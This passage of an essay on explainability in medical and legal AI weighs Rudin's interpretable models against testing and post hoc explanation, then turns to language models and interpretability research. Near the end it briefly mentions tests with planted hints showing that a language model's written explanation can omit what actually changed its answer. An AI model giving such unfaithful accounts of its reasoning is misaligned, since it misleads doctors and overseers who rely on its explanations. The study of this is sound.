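Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that people making high-stakes decisions should avoid opaque models altogether. She argues that if a simple explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, people could use the explanation instead of the model. If the match is imperfect, the explanation is sometimes wrong. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and the user doesn't know which one.

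Even an explanation that predicts the model's output well can give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is software that uses a defendant's age and criminal record, but not race, to predict whether they will be arrested again. Because all three are correlated in the data, someone could fit a fairly accurate "explanation" that attributes the prediction to the defendant's race. A judge who read it would wrongly believe that the software had used race.

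She also denies that readable models are usually less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful items such as age or a test result, she finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. COMPAS, a commercial program used in American courts, requires more than 130 items about each defendant, but three if-then rules about age and past crimes predicted arrest as accurately. A shorter form is also easier to fill in correctly. If each item independently has a 1 per cent chance of a typing error, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 items will contain at least one error, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three items.

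Readable models can become more accurate because people can see what is wrong with them. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using messy records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the methods she tried differed by at most 1 per cent. Interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again made a much bigger difference.

The main difficulty for Rudin's argument is that many medical and legal tasks start with a scan or a pile of documents, not a short table of facts. She accepts that deep learning has a large advantage on images and that interpretability is harder to define there, but replies that researchers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. She also says she has never met a high-stakes problem that required a completely opaque model. That is one researcher's experience, though it covers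 medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance.

A readable model can still be wrong, like the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. Rudin can answer that a doctor was able to see that error and remove it. But reading the three rules about arrest, like reading MYCIN's rules, shows only what they are, and a judge would still need a reason to think they are fair.

### Testing instead of explaining

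London argues that in medicine, whether a treatment works matters more than whether anyone knows why. According to Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard's account of his argument, doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain, and still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. A less accurate program puts patients at risk, so without good evidence of a compensating benefit, London writes, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice".

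Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard object that an accurate program makes patients healthier only if doctors act on its advice. Suppose an opaque program gives correct advice for 90 patients in 100 and a readable one for 80. If doctors follow 80 per cent of the opaque program's correct advice but 95 per cent of the readable program's, 72 patients benefit from the opaque program and 76 from the readable one.

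London can accept the arithmetic, because his argument allows for a less accurate model with a proven benefit. The dispute then depends on how doctors behave. In the recent study, faculty physicians adopted advice from AI and from human specialists at nearly identical rates, which suggests that doctors may no longer be very reluctant to follow AI advice. But a doctor who readily follows opaque advice will also follow it when it is wrong.

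The comparison with drugs also has a weakness. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, so doctors can rely on old trials, but a vendor can change its program overnight, and a program trained at one hospital may have learned patterns peculiar to that hospital. The pneumonia network did well on patients held back for testing and would still have been dangerous. Supporters of testing can reasonably reply that this was the wrong test, and that a hospital should test a program under the conditions in which it will be used, and again after each change. Such testing is slower and more expensive than measuring accuracy once.

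Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues made a similar recommendation in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 for a different reason. They doubted that the available methods could explain a decision about an individual patient well enough for a doctor to rely on it. They therefore recommended thorough testing, both at the hospital where a program was developed and elsewhere, and advised against requiring explainability for clinical use. Testing on thousands of patients can't show whether the program is right about a particular one, but they would argue that an unreliable explanation can't either, and may make the doctor overconfident.

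Rudin and London disagree mainly about who should bear the burden of proof. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin proposes forbidding opaque models in decisions that deeply affect lives unless the organisation using one can prove that no readable model has similar accuracy. This rule permits an opaque model that is better than any readable one, and London's argument gives no reason to prefer an opaque model that is only equally accurate. But it is almost impossible to prove that no good readable model exists, because somebody could always search for longer, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* acknowledges that the rule would leave opaque models with few high-stakes uses, if any. London would instead put the burden on anyone who wants to give up measured accuracy.

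Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, compares post hoc explanation, reliance on tested performance, and models designed to be readable. He judges readable design the most promising for medicine because opacity makes it harder to know whether a model will work on new patients and harder for doctors to work well with the model.

### The defence of post hoc explanation

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) sets out the case against these explanations before answering it. It cites an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which post hoc methods produced reassuring explanations for untrained networks, which had learned nothing for the explanations to describe.

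*Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* presents a readable model of where to send patients after hospital. The researchers also ran SHAP on the model as though it were opaque, and report that it did not come close to recovering the reasons they already knew from the model's weights. This is evidence against reading a SHAP chart as a list of a model's weights. It is weaker evidence that SHAP malfunctioned, because a weight gives the effect of changing one input by one unit, while SHAP divides a particular prediction among the inputs, and the two can differ even when both are correct.

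The final version of *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) concedes that these explanations don't replicate a model's reasoning. It argues that they can still give users a working understanding of the system, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify decisions made with AI. Hatherley also co-wrote the 2023 article, which found that such methods could not yet solve the problem of opacity. The two positions are compatible, since the later article also says that post hoc explanations are no "silver-bullet solution".

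Other defenders compare these explanations with simplified laws in science. One argument collected in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* is that a simplified account of a neural network can help people understand the network, just as the ideal gas law helps them understand real gases although no real gas obeys it exactly.

Engineers know roughly when the gas law fails, for example at very high pressure, and use something else, but a doctor looking at a saliency map usually can't tell when it is unreliable. A vendor could provide that guidance by testing how closely an explanation method follows its program for different kinds of patient, and publishing where the method fails. Without that guidance, doctors can still use a post hoc explanation as a hint about what to check, as long as the reasons they write in the patient's notes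 are medical ones that would hold without it.

### When the system writes its own explanation

Most of this argument was about programs that produce a single number or label, with a separate method to explain it. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that post hoc explanations come from a separate mechanism with no formal connection to the original model. That objection doesn't quite fit a language model, which writes both the answer and the explanation in the same prose. But the explanation can still leave out what changed the answer, as the tests with planted hints showed.

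Rudin's alternative is also harder to apply, because nobody has a short set of rules that can answer whatever a doctor or lawyer might type. A hospital can still use readable programs for the parts of the work that allow it. For the 81-year-old patient, a program could calculate the antibiotic dose from rule 112, and a language model could put the reason into plain words. This arrangement would be close to XPLAIN's, but with better English, and the doctor could check the explanation against the rule.

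Testing performance has become harder too. Hospitals can check a model that only predicts pneumonia deaths once they know which patients died. But people ask a general medical assistant millions of different questions, many of which have no agreed answer.

Recent medical writing holds that the usefulness of an explanation must be demonstrated. Giorgetti, Contissa and Basile (2025), in *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship*, ask whether explainability is worth seeking and, if so, how far. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, warn that a persuasive explanation may be poor evidence that a prediction is reliable, and ask what an explanation should enable a doctor or patient to do. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a November 2026 review, notes that explanations can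 raise doctors' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged.

Some researchers examine a model's internal values to avoid relying on its own account of its reasoning. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave a small Claude model the case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check. They found internal activity that represented pre-eclampsia, a diagnosis the question had not mentioned. When they suppressed this activity, the model suggested a symptom of a different condition. This is much stronger evidence that the diagnosis influenced the answer than a written rationale would be.

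Such work is far from clinical use. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and each account simplified what the model had done. If a tool is closed, only the vendor or an auditor it admits could use the method, perhaps to investigate a suspected fault. For example, a legal publisher could test whether its own product chooses citations largely by matching names, as van Dort and Heuss found a small model did.

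Even a complete account of a model's internal steps would only be a trace of how it reached its answer. It might show a lawyer that a precedent had really influenced the answer, but she would still have to read the case to find out whether it supports her client.
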